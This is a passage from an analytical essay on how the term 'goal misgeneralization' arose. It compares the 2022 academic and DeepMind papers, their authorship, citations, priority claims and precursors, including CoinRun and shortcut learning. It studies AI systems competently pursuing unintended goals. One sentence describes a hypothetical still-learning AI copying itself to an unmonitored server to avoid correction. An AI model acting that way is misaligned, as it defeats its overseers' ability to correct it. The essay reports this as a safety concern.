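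Soares thought these problems needed different solutions. Designers have to get the first AI's concept of happiness right even in situations that only a very powerful system could bring about. They have to get the second AI to care about one particular concept at all. He thought that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had conflated the two problems under the name "goal misgeneralization".

He found the word misleading for both AIs, especially the second. He argued that primates had hardly any concept of genetic fitness, so they weren't extending one badly when they became smart enough to invent condoms. He also worried that people would dismiss the problem as a lack of skill that a smarter AI would overcome. A capable AI will probably understand what people mean by happiness but won't necessarily pursue it.

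The CoinRun results give Soares some support. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic seems to have valued something other than the coin all along, rather than valuing the coin and applying that value wrongly.

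Steven Byrnes, who had used the term himself, replied that "generalization" can describe what an agent does without implying that it generalizes in its head. An agent gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and whatever it does there is how it generalized. The "mis" means that the programmer thinks this was wrong. Another commenter, whom Byrnes called Joe, accepted this but thought the word suggested that there was a natural, correct way to generalize. Joe offered "malgeneralization" as an alternative, but worried that people would read it as short for "malicious generalization".

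Byrnes is right about how the 2022 papers use the word, since both define the failure by behavior. Soares's primate example therefore doesn't count against the definitions. Soares's concern about how people hear the word is a separate matter, and Byrnes didn't claim to know whether it had confused anyone.

One of the ICML paper's authors also seems to have joined the thread, since one comment quotes the paper's definition and calls it "our definition". This commenter would count only the second AI as a case of goal misgeneralization, not the first. If designers reward an AI for making people happy and it does so in a horrible way, it is still doing well on the training objective, so the problem is the reward.

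The same commenter called the definition "flawed in many ways" and gave two examples:

- A reward function takes what happens in the training environment and returns a number, whereas an agent might have a model of the world beyond that environment. The CoinRun reward concerns only the game, so a reward function of this kind couldn't express, for example, a goal about the computer that the game runs on.
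- It is "generally sketchy" to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution.

The commenter knew of no other definition without flaws of about the same size.

The second flaw also affects the commenter's verdict on the opiate cells. To say that the first AI is doing well on the training objective, someone has to decide that the reward for happiness applies to drugged prisoners, who never appeared in training. If it doesn't, the AI is doing badly and has misgeneralized after all. Another commenter noticed that it "genuinely mattered" whether the people in the cells had actually become happy. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because the game gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, but there may be no settled answer about whether a reward based on human judgment applies in a new situation.

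This difficulty comes from combining the two approaches of 2021. The name follows Shah's approach, in which the reward doesn't apply outside training, but the ICML definition still requires low reward in the test, so the reward must be correct there. In practice this works well for video games, where the program calculates the reward in any level.

Another reader suggested that the new term tidied up a "zoo" of inner alignment failures from the 2019 paper but lost some distinctions between them. This seems fair. Hubinger and colleagues had distinguished a robot that cleans because of a proxy from one that cleans because it has a false belief about dirt, and "goal misgeneralization" doesn't specify which mechanism is at work. But nobody could confidently identify the mechanism in the CoinRun agent, so the older terms would have been hard to apply to it.

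### What the renaming did to credit

The best argument for the new name is that it described the evidence more accurately. The experiments showed competent behavior toward the wrong goal but did not show what caused it. "Inner misalignment" would have suggested to many readers that the network contained a planner. By 2021 the term also had so many meanings that one forum commenter called it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word into which everyone packs their own meaning. The same commenter liked the 2021 preprint because it distinguished objective robustness from capability robustness without having to define inner alignment.

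The name also connected the problem to generalization, which machine learning researchers already studied, including in models that rely on features that only happen to go along with the right answer. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues listed several known cases as goal misgeneralization. One system was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler. In another program's training pictures, wolves always appeared with snow, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise.

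Langosco and colleagues were more careful about such cases. They thought capabilities and goals were difficult to separate in an image classifier, whereas in reinforcement learning the two roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding the reward. Their caution seems right, since it isn't clear what skill the wolf classifier kept besides recognizing features such as snow. DeepMind's broader use of the name introduced more readers to the problem, but it also gave earlier research on image classifiers a name that the researchers had never used.

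The same thing happened to the forum writing. Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimization three years before the DeepMind paper, and used it to explain how capabilities might generalize without the objective. But the DeepMind paper calls it "a type of goal misgeneralization", so someone who first meets it there could easily think it was a later refinement of that idea.

Hubinger had already made mesa-optimization a special case in 2020, before the renaming, when he treated inner alignment as one way to get objective robustness. So the broader category was partly his work too, and the new name replaced his term for it. Readers who look up "goal misgeneralization" will more likely find the two 2022 papers than his post, which a search for "objective robustness" would have led them to. The ICML paper helps by giving the old name and citing his post for it, but readers who know only the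 new term and skip the paper's discussion of related work may still miss the post.

Forum ideas also continued to shape the work under its new name. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post about their paper, the DeepMind team credited "Evan", presumably Hubinger, with the idea behind the paper's tree gridworld example, which is that continual learning doesn't remove the problem of goal misgeneralization. A system that is still learning might put itself beyond further correction, such as by copying itself to a server where nobody is training it.

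Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, presented the academic team's experiments under the older name in "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". Unlike the name "goal misgeneralization", his title credits the people who had predicted the failure. The title is accurate if "inner misalignment" covers any competent pursuit of the wrong goal, as abergal had proposed. It overstates the result if the term has its 2019 meaning, because nobody had shown that the CoinRun agent was a mesa-optimizer.

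The academic team therefore had good reason to change the name, and it acknowledged the sources of both names. DeepMind could have avoided most of the confusion about the older idea by writing that a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is one possible cause of goal misgeneralization. The ICML paper says nearly this, without making the 2019 theory sound like a branch of the 2022 one.

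## Authors, acknowledgements and reference lists across the versions

The academic team's paper changed authors as well as terminology between versions. Seven people are listed as authors on at least one version, but only Langosco and Sharkey are listed on all of them.

| Version | Authors, in order |
|---|---|
| arXiv preprint, 2021 | Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le, Sharkey |
| ICML workshop page, 2021 | Langosco, Sharkey |
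| ICML proceedings, 2022 | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger |
| Later arXiv versions | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Orseau, Krueger |

Between 2021 and 2022, Koch moved from first author to second and Sharkey from last to third. Krueger, who like Langosco was at the University of Cambridge, became last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior researcher. The first page of the arXiv version lists Langosco, Koch and Sharkey as equal contributors, but neither the author order nor a citation to "Langosco et al." shows this.

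Le was an author of the 2021 version but not the 2022 version, and the team has not published a reason. The coin, maze and keys experiments stayed in the paper, so citing only the 2022 version for them leaves out Le, who was an author when they first appeared.

It is also unclear why the workshop byline lists only Langosco and Sharkey, since the entry has the same title as the five-author preprint and its abstract describes the same kind of demonstrations. The website's list may be incomplete, or the team may have submitted the work under only those two names.

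Only Orseau's case comes with an explanation. In a footnote, the team wrote that he "joined and contributed after the ICML deadline for author inclusion", and so appears on the arXiv version but not on the official submission. Orseau worked at DeepMind and was first author of *Agents and Devices*, the framework behind the team's definition. The footnote suggests that the team would have put him on the proceedings paper if ICML had allowed it, so the official list of five may leave out someone whose work is in the paper.

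### Contributions and thanks

The team also published a statement of contributions, which shows who did what more clearly than the byline. It credits Sharkey with the CoinRun experiment, the team's best-known result, which readers who know it from a citation to "Langosco et al." would naturally attribute to Langosco. Krueger, who wasn't an author in 2021, made his most visible contribution by proposing the framework from *Agents and Devices*, which strongly influenced the definition.

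The code for the game environments is in Jacob Pfau's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the training program is in an account called jbkjr. That is also the username on the forum post of June 2021, and it presumably belongs to Jack Koch, whose initials it contains. An account only shows who hosted the code, so other people may have written parts of it.

The training program was based on public code by Hojoon Lee, and Max Chiswick helped adapt it. The team cited Lee and thanked Chiswick, who also helped organize the AI Safety Camp. This seems reasonable, since Lee wrote the code for other purposes and Chiswick apparently only assisted. But the same kind of work can lead to authorship, thanks or a citation, depending on how closely someone was involved in the project.

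Sharkey, who worked on the project, became an author. Hubinger and Barnett had published their maze and keys designs in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues cited each of them when they introduced the relevant experiment. This is the normal way to credit a published idea, though many papers do less for forum posts.

Hubinger and Shah are harder to classify, because they also advised the team during the project. In 2021 the team gave them "special thanks" for "guidance and feedback throughout the course of this project". In 2022 it thanked both again, and also thanked Shah for the name. Some groups would have offered authorship to people who guided a project throughout, while others would expect an author to have run experiments or written part of the text. The team's choice can't be called wrong without knowing how much guidance the two men gave or whether either wanted to be an author. The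 choice did affect the credit that citation databases record, because they count citations to Hubinger's posts but not acknowledgements.

The funding changed too. In 2021 it came from the AI Safety Camp and MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Taylor had developed the idea of daemons. The 2022 acknowledgements list the Camp, Open Philanthropy (a grantmaking organization), and separate funding for Sharkey. MIRI had therefore funded some of the early work as well as employing people who wrote about the problem, but a reader of the 2022 version would see only their writing and not the funding.

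### How the academic team described its debts

In the 2021 preprint, the team called *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) "the main inspiration" for its work. The preprint also cited four forum posts: Mikulik's "2-D Robustness", Barnett's post on keys and chests, Hubinger's maze proposal, and Hubinger's post on terminology. It cited none of the writing on daemons from 2016 and 2017.

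The 2022 paper gives a longer history of the problem. Langosco and colleagues traced it to "public non-academic discussions" going back to 2016, and added Yudkowsky's page on daemons, Christiano's post on the universal prior and LessWrong's wiki entry on mesa-optimization to their references. They also added Jessica Taylor's January 2017 post on the motivations for some of MIRI's research, but did not cite her later posts on whether ideal agents would have daemons. They described Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik as "perhaps the first" to distinguish a failure of capabilities from a failure of goals.

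In 2021 the team described Hubinger and colleagues as its main inspiration, and in 2022 it listed them as one entry in a longer history of who had the idea before. The change need not mean the team had demoted them, since a paper can inspire a project without being the earliest on the subject. The later account is fairer to Yudkowsky, Christiano and Taylor, but readers learn less from it about how the project came about.

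"Perhaps" is sensible here because people had expressed the idea vaguely at first. Mikulik co-authored both of the works named, so naming two spreads the credit less widely than it seems to.

The team's wrong date of 2020 for Hubinger's maze proposal also makes it look later than Barnett's post, which in fact followed it.

Although much of the story took place on forums, the team also drew on academic research. In 2021 it compared its problem with a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had distinguished two reasons for this difficulty in "Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016). Some reward functions can never be told apart by behavior. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Others could be told apart, but the observer hasn't seen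 the agent in a situation where they would lead to different actions.

The CoinRun agent has a version of the second difficulty, except that the agent, rather than an observer, lacks the information. Amin and Singh showed that an observer can reduce the ambiguity by watching an agent in environments that work differently. Moving the coin in some training levels is a similar remedy. The connection to inverse reinforcement learning helped machine learning researchers see what was new.

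In 2022 the team added another academic predecessor, "Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning" (2010), by Singh and three colleagues. They had used the analogy with evolution six years before Yudkowsky's page on daemons. They had also found that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. They saw the proxy as helpful, while Yudkowsky and Hubinger worried about what happens when it stops matching the original goal. Langosco and colleagues still credited Singh's group with observing that proxies can be easier to pursue than the real goal, so this part of the explanation did not come only from the forums.

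### What DeepMind cited

In their opening paragraph, Shah and colleagues cited both Hubinger and colleagues and the academic team, their two most important predecessors, for the idea that a system may pursue an unintended goal even if its designers specified the right one. Under related work, they listed the academic team's three game environments and explained what their own examples added, which made clear that DeepMind was not claiming to have demonstrated the failure first.

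The rest of their history is much shorter than the academic team's. The table shows which earlier works each group cited.

| Earlier work | Academic team, 2021 | Academic team, 2022 | DeepMind, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues on proxies (2010) | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky on daemons (2016) | No | Yes | No |
| Christiano on the universal prior (2016) | No | Yes | No |
| Taylor on MIRI's research (2017) | No | Yes | No |
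| Leike and colleagues on reward modeling (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Agents and Devices* (2018) | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Embedded Agency* (2019) | No | Yes | No |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mikulik, "2-D Robustness" (2019) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hubinger's maze proposal (2019) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barnett's keys and chests (2019) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hubinger on terminology (2020) | Yes | Yes | No |

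Researchers sometimes cite earlier work without recognizing it as a predecessor. DeepMind cited Leike and colleagues only for a possible remedy, in which AI models help people evaluate other models, not for the reward-result gap.

DeepMind cited two other forum posts, so a rule against citing forums can't explain why it left out the four. One was a report by Beth Barnes and three co-authors on using debates between AI systems to check their answers. The other was Christiano's "What failure looks like", which the team cited for the idea that one AI failure might set off others. Neither is about where the idea of goal misgeneralization came from.

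Most of the omissions are excusable. The maze and keys experiments came from the academic team's paper, which credits Hubinger and Barnett for the designs, and DeepMind cited that paper. A reader who follows the reference will find both names, but one who doesn't will think the academic team designed all three environments. People who originate ideas often lose credit this way, because each new paper cites the most recent one and relies on it to credit earlier work.

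The omission of Hubinger's post on terminology matters more. Shah and colleagues presented their definition as better partly because it does not need the 2019 paper's "structural assumptions" about internal search, but Hubinger's 2020 definition of objective robustness did not need them either. DeepMind's definition still differs from his, especially in its test for capabilities. But by comparing it only with his earlier work, the team made its departure from his position look larger than it was.

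DeepMind also had a source that the academic team did not use, a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's own safety team, called "Building safe artificial intelligence". They distinguished three kinds of objective:

- The ideal objective is what the designers really want.
- The design objective is what they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

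In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives agree, and only the revealed objective differs. Shah and colleagues used these terms to explain goal misgeneralization, so DeepMind could describe the mismatch a year before *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out. But the three objectives alone don't distinguish a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. The academic team credited that distinction to Hubinger and colleagues and to Mikulik.

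In its acknowledgements, the DeepMind team thanked six people by name, and unnamed others, for feedback. It thanked one of the six, Ed Hughes, again for telling the team about the agent that follows an anti-expert. Hughes had helped build that agent. Neither Hubinger nor anyone from the academic team is on the list.

The team credited "Evan", presumably Hubinger, with the idea behind the tree gridworld only in its forum post, where academic readers were least likely to see it. The team thanked Hughes in the paper for one example and could have thanked Hubinger there for another. This omission is harder to excuse than a missing citation to a forum post, because a reader has no reference to follow. It was probably an oversight, since the team gave the credit openly in the post.

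### From "Koch et al." to "Di Langosco et al."

In the first version of their paper, dated 4 October 2022, Shah and colleagues cited the academic team as "Koch et al." Their reference list gave the team's paper its 2022 title but its 2021 author list, so it credited Le, who was no longer on the byline, and omitted Krueger, who was. It also put Koch first, and most readers see only the first author's name in an "et al." citation.

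The mistake most likely happened because the 2021 preprint and the 2022 paper share one arXiv record. Someone who had saved the reference in 2021 could easily have updated the title and forgotten the authors. The mistake would have been easy to avoid, since the proceedings had been out since July. DeepMind corrected it in the second version, on 2 November, which cites "Di Langosco et al." and gives the page numbers in the proceedings.

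Lauro Langosco, the first author, signed the arXiv version with that name, but ICML's website, which gives full names, lists him as Lauro Langosco di Langosco. ML Anthology, an online catalogue of machine learning papers, treats "Di Langosco" as his surname and "Lauro Langosco" as his first names, so it lists the paper under "Di Langosco et al." DeepMind's corrected reference list also has the paper under D, between Dennett and El-Yaniv, where someone looking for Langosco would probably miss it.

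"Koch et al.", "Langosco et al." and "Di Langosco et al." can all refer to the same work. "Koch et al." is correct for the 2021 preprint, so a reader has to check the name against the title to tell whether a citation is wrong. Someone who counts citations by first author could easily mistake the three forms for separate papers, and might even conclude that Langosco's group had repeated earlier work by Koch's.

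Even after the correction, the author list depends on which version is cited. Orseau is listed on the current arXiv version but not in the proceedings, so a citation can be accurate with or without him. To credit everyone, researchers would have to cite the 2021 preprint for Le and a later arXiv version for Krueger and Orseau, which few are likely to do.

### How separate the two teams were

The academic team's paper and DeepMind's share no authors, but the people who wrote them knew each other's work well, and some had worked together.

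Shah is the clearest link between the academic team and DeepMind's. He had proposed an experiment of this kind in 2019, guided the academic team through its project, and named the phenomenon. He then co-led DeepMind's paper with Vikrant Varma. Hubinger also advised the academic team and apparently supplied an idea for DeepMind's paper. On the academic team, Orseau worked at DeepMind and Krueger had once interned there.

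Mikulik is a less obvious link. In 2020 he co-wrote a DeepMind blog post, "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity", with Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar, Zac Kenton and others. Those four were among the seven people who wrote DeepMind's goal misgeneralization paper, so most of that team had already written about a related problem with Mikulik, whose "2-D Robustness" had put capability and objective on separate axes. This doesn't prove that he discussed "2-D Robustness" with them, but it would be strange if none of them knew of it.

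The two groups also knew about each other's papers, since each cited the other's.

The two papers are therefore not independent discoveries. Both groups had learned the idea from many of the same people and the same 2019 paper, so it is no surprise that they used the same name and made the same distinction between capabilities and goals. Their agreement is some evidence that the idea is a natural one and doesn't depend on the assumptions of a particular circle, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had reached the idea without any contact.

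DeepMind's replication is about as good a check on whether the CoinRun result was a fluke as one by researchers with no ties to the academic team would have been. DeepMind trained its own agents, which could have gone for the coin but ran past it, and Shah's advice to the academic team in 2021 could not have caused that.

The overlap does affect which experiments the groups chose to run. People who share a theory tend to look for failures in the same places, and both groups built most of their environments hoping to see this one. A second set of examples from such a closely connected team doesn't double the evidence that goal misgeneralization is common. Experiments by a group that had never heard of the theory and had no reason to expect the failure would have been a better test.

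## Whether the claims to be first hold

Both groups' 2022 claims to be first mostly hold if read literally. Their significance is less clear, because other machine learning researchers had been studying similar failures for years, usually in image classifiers and under other names.

### What the groups claimed

Langosco and colleagues worded their main claim in three ways. In the proceedings abstract, they claimed "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of goal misgeneralization. The arXiv abstract leaves out "explicit". The discussion section includes "explicit" but limits the claim to "deep RL systems" (neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning).

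The word "explicit" makes the claim easier to defend, because an agent with the wrong goal existed before the team's experiments. Another group had already trained and published a CoinRun agent, and when the team moved the coin, that agent ran past it too. Nobody had pointed this out, so the team could still be the first to demonstrate the problem.

Their other claim, that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work", is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the related work section, Langosco and colleagues wrote that a 2019 report by Hubinger and his co-authors had focused on goal misgeneralization caused by mesa-optimization. Both statements can be true only if the report wasn't academic work, or if focusing on one cause of a failure is different from focusing on the failure. Excluding the report seems too strict, since it had formal definitions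 and had been on arXiv for three years. The second reading is more reasonable, because the report is mainly about mesa-optimizers. The team also made a more careful claim, that earlier research on out-of-distribution generalization had "largely failed to distinguish" the two kinds of failure.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Koch and Langosco "independently proposed the idea of demonstrating goal misgeneralization", presumably meaning independently of each other. Hubinger and Barnett had both proposed such demonstrations on the forums in 2019, so the team was first only in carrying one out.

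Shah and colleagues at DeepMind made narrower claims. They said they were applying "the lens of goal misgeneralization for the first time" to two settings. One was agent-induced distribution shift, in which an agent's own behavior puts it in a new situation. The other was few-shot learning without reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

### Proxies, lava and brake lights

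The oldest academic precursor is *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), in which Singh, Lewis and colleagues looked for reward functions that would lead to evolutionary success across different environments. The reward an agent learns from was therefore a separate objective from the success that a designer wants or evolution selects for, and the two need not match.

But the designer in their framework picks the proxy and gives it to the agent as its reward. Suppose a designer wants an agent to survive and rewards it for eating. If the agent later eats itself to death, it has learned what it was rewarded for, and in the vocabulary of 2022 the reward was misspecified. The CoinRun agent had the right reward and picked up a proxy anyway. Singh and colleagues helped explain why a proxy can be easier to pursue than the real goal, but they didn't describe an agent learning a proxy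 from a correct reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) came closer in one of its experiments. Victoria Krakovna, one of its co-authors, later co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 paper, and another, Laurent Orseau, co-wrote the academic team's.

In their "lava world", an agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. After training, the experimenters moved the bridge up or down by one square. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so an agent that spends a whole 100-step episode without reaching it scores −100. The two agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5. They behaved erratically, for example by running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for the entire episode.

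These agents had lost their competence. No sensible goal explains bumping into a wall. The agent that ran at the lava had only ever seen one layout, so it may just have been repeating memorized moves rather than competently heading for the place where the bridge used to be, the way the maze agent headed for its corner. Leike and colleagues avoided training on many layouts because that would have made the test much less demanding. Langosco and colleagues later listed varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, so the lava experiment was unlikely to produce it.

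The 2017 paper also divided safety problems into two categories, neither of which fits goal misgeneralization well. Each environment had a reward function, which the agent received, and a hidden performance function, which expressed what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues called a problem one of specification if the two functions differed and one of robustness if they were identical. CoinRun with the moved coin would be a robustness problem, because its reward is correct.

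They then suggested that specification problems should probably have priority. A more robust agent gets more reward, they argued, so any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to fix the fault. This assumes that the agent is pursuing the reward. An agent whose behavioral objective is to reach the right end of the level already does very well by that objective, and finding the coin wouldn't help it do better. More training with moved coins would correct the agent, but it has no incentive to seek that training. Separating competence from goal exposes this gap in the argument, which is a good reason to think the distinction added more than a new label.

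*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied systems that learn by copying an expert. In its main illustration, a network learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recorded driving well but drives badly on the road, because the light only comes on once the car is already braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to pedestrians instead, and drives well.

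They tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. They found a similar pattern in other researchers' simulated driving results. A network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

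Their remedy was to treat each possible set of causes as a hypothesis. If n features might matter, there are 2ⁿ sets. With only a pedestrian and a brake light, the four sets are both, the pedestrian alone, the light alone, and neither. They trained a single network that could base its actions on any of these sets and ignore the other features. Then they ran it with different sets and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do where the sets led to different actions. Like moving the coin in some training levels, this helps by creating situations where features that used to occur together no longer do.

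So the cause of the failure is nearly the same as in CoinRun. But de Haan and colleagues compared the networks' performance and didn't ask whether a failing network was competently doing something else. The car in their illustration may still steer perfectly well, but it is hard to say what goal it has. "Brake when the light is on" is a rule for turning inputs into actions, so under the academic team's definition the car would probably count as a device.

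They also claimed that theirs was, "to our knowledge", the first effort to deal directly with causal structure in imitation learning. The academic team could have qualified its claim in the same way.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

The closest precursor is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a survey of failures in neural networks. It came out as a preprint in April 2020, 13 months before the academic team's own preprint, and then in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The survey defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under more challenging conditions.

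In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could go by shape, size (the moons are smaller) or location, and ordinary test pictures can't show which it uses. When the researchers changed the locations, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had gone by location.

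The network was still sorting pictures by location as well as ever, although its score alone suggests a loss of competence. A test with every star in a moon's position and every moon in a star's would have made this obvious, because the network would have been wrong nearly every time, whereas guessing would be right half the time. In DeepMind's cultural transmission example, the agent paired with the anti-expert scored far worse than one that moved at random, which requires some skill.

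Geirhos and colleagues understood this point in general terms. They described such errors as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", rather than a failure to learn or to generalize at all. For example, networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with great confidence, and classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. The cat example closely resembles the academic team's maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line.

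This is most of the distinction that the academic team said earlier research had largely missed, but it leaves out the agent. In their paragraph on reinforcement learning, Geirhos and colleagues discussed a program that exploited its reward by pausing Tetris to avoid losing, and the difficulty of moving robots from simulation to the real world. They did not mention an agent that has a correct reward but skilfully pursues something else.

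Robert Geirhos and his colleagues might also have objected to the word "goal". "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" applies to machine learning a rule from animal psychology, that nobody should explain behaviour by a higher ability if a simpler process explains it well enough. In one of its examples, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, but they were smelling the paint. By this rule, the CoinRun agent took a shortcut and there is no need to say it had a goal. That description understates the agent's skill at getting through new levels, but the rule is a useful check against seeing a goal in every consistent mistake.

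Later in 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a more general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. As Langosco and colleagues summarized it, a deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so practitioners may have to supply extra information to choose between them.

Both 2022 papers cite this work, and both treat goal misgeneralization as one consequence of underspecification. In CoinRun and the first maze, the training levels don't determine which states earn the reward. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the failure is unavoidable in such cases if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match what the designers wanted. Underspecification explains how a network can learn the wrong goal, but it applies equally to a network that breaks down in a new situation. Shah and colleagues made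 this point when they called goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness in which the behavior has to stay coherent.

### Rulers, hospitals, smiles and snow

An appendix to DeepMind's paper makes it harder to say who was first. In it, Shah and colleagues wrote that the problem of spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and gave four main examples from earlier research.

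| Published | Intended target | What the classifier may have detected instead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Wolves | Snow | It answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" otherwise |
| 2016 | Criminals, from photographs of faces | Smiles and frowns | Critics suggested that the non-criminals in the data were smiling and the criminals frowning |
| 2018 | Malignant skin lesions | Rulers | It was more likely to answer "malignant" if the picture included a ruler |
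| 2018 | Pneumonia | Which hospital took the X-ray | It was more likely to predict pneumonia for hospitals with sicker patients |

If this reading is right, goal misgeneralization was in print at least five years before the academic team's first preprint. To train the wolf classifier, Marco Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them, which is the same design as putting the cheese in the same corner of every training maze. Their paper was about explaining classifiers' predictions and didn't need a theory of goals, but they did set out to produce a classifier that relied on the wrong feature. "Explicit" then has to mean that the researchers described the result as competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which makes the claim to be first partly a claim about vocabulary.

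However, not all four examples fit DeepMind's own definition, which requires that the system do some other task well and that someone could quickly tune it to do the intended task.

- The wolf classifier fits best. It consistently answers according to the snow, and a few pictures of wolves on grass might well be enough to correct it, although Shah and colleagues didn't report that anyone had tried.
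- The lesion classifier was only *more likely* to answer "malignant" when there was a ruler. This shows that rulers influenced it, but not that it was good at detecting them.
- In the criminality study, the smiles are a critic's explanation of what might be wrong with the data. (Shah and colleagues called the study controversial and said they did not endorse such research.)
- The pneumonia classifier was very good at something else. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it could identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. But they also wrote that it hadn't learned much about pneumonia, so it may not have been capable of the intended task.

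The pneumonia case has another difficulty. The classifier did badly on scans from new hospitals, and a classifier that has only learned to recognize certain hospitals can't recognize one it has never seen. Its misgeneralized goal therefore doesn't explain what it does on those scans. A misgeneralized goal can explain the error with a husky in the snow, because that classifier can still detect the snow.

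Langosco and colleagues had already given a reason for leaving such cases out. They accepted that image classifiers relying on unreliable features show "a form of competent misgeneralization", but said it was difficult in supervised learning (training on labelled examples) to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal. As an illustration, they asked "are adversarial examples bugs or features"? An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify it. Some researchers think the network is picking up patterns that people can't see but that really do predict the label. On that view, the network is good at its task but uses the wrong evidence, though the same error could also mean that it is just bad at recognising images.

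This reply is mostly convincing. A classifier produces only one label per picture, so there is little other behavior in which it could show skill. The CoinRun agent shows its skill over hundreds of moves, most of which would be useful whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. DeepMind's own tables reflect this difference. Shah and colleagues listed the monster gridworld agent's capabilities as collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters. For all four image classifiers they listed only "Image feature detection", which almost any working classifier can do.

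The academic team defined goal misgeneralization as something that happens to reinforcement learning agents, so no image classifier could have come first under its definition. Under DeepMind's broader definition, the wolf classifier probably came first, and the team's claim holds only with the words "in deep RL systems".

None of the five precursors overturns this limited version of the claim. In these works, researchers had trained agents that failed after a distribution shift and had shown that networks can consistently follow the wrong cue, but none had shown a reinforcement learning agent keeping its skills and using them for a goal other than its correct reward. An earlier case may exist in a paper written for another purpose, which would count against "first" but perhaps not against "first explicit".

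### DeepMind's two settings

Whether DeepMind's claims hold also depends on their exact wording. Agent-induced distribution shift was a familiar problem by 2022, and de Haan and colleagues had relied on it in 2019. Once a policy trained to copy an expert starts to act, its actions determine what it sees next, and these situations differ from the ones in the expert's recordings. Langosco and colleagues also noted, in the arXiv version of their paper, that an agent changes its training distribution whenever its policy changes during learning.

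Shah and colleagues claimed to have looked at such shifts as a source of goal misgeneralization, and their experiments support this. In the monster gridworld, the agent itself destroys the monsters and then keeps collecting shields. A version trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. They also tried a variant of the tree gridworld in which a forest with no trees left could never grow back. The agent still cut down every tree and could not recover. Hubinger apparently suggested the idea behind the tree example, so here too their claim to be first applies only to the experiment.

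DeepMind's claim about few-shot learning depends on the qualifier "few-shot". If the wolf classifier is a case of goal misgeneralization, as DeepMind's appendix suggests, then cases without reinforcement learning were already known. There were also language examples. Geirhos and colleagues described how Google's language model BERT did better than chance at choosing the correct line of argument just by looking for words such as "not". BERT had learned from a dataset, whereas Gopher picked up its misleading pattern from ten examples in a prompt, with no change to the network. This is a real but small difference, and DeepMind doesn't claim more than that.

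## How later papers divide the credit

Most readers will learn about goal misgeneralization from a sentence or two in a later paper, and they will credit whoever the paper cites for it.

Five works published between 2022 and 2026 divide the credit in different ways. Two are attempts to prevent goal misgeneralization, and three are broader arguments about AI risk. Some of their authors are much closer to the original teams than others. Because these works were picked for variety, they can show that a citation habit exists but not how common it is.

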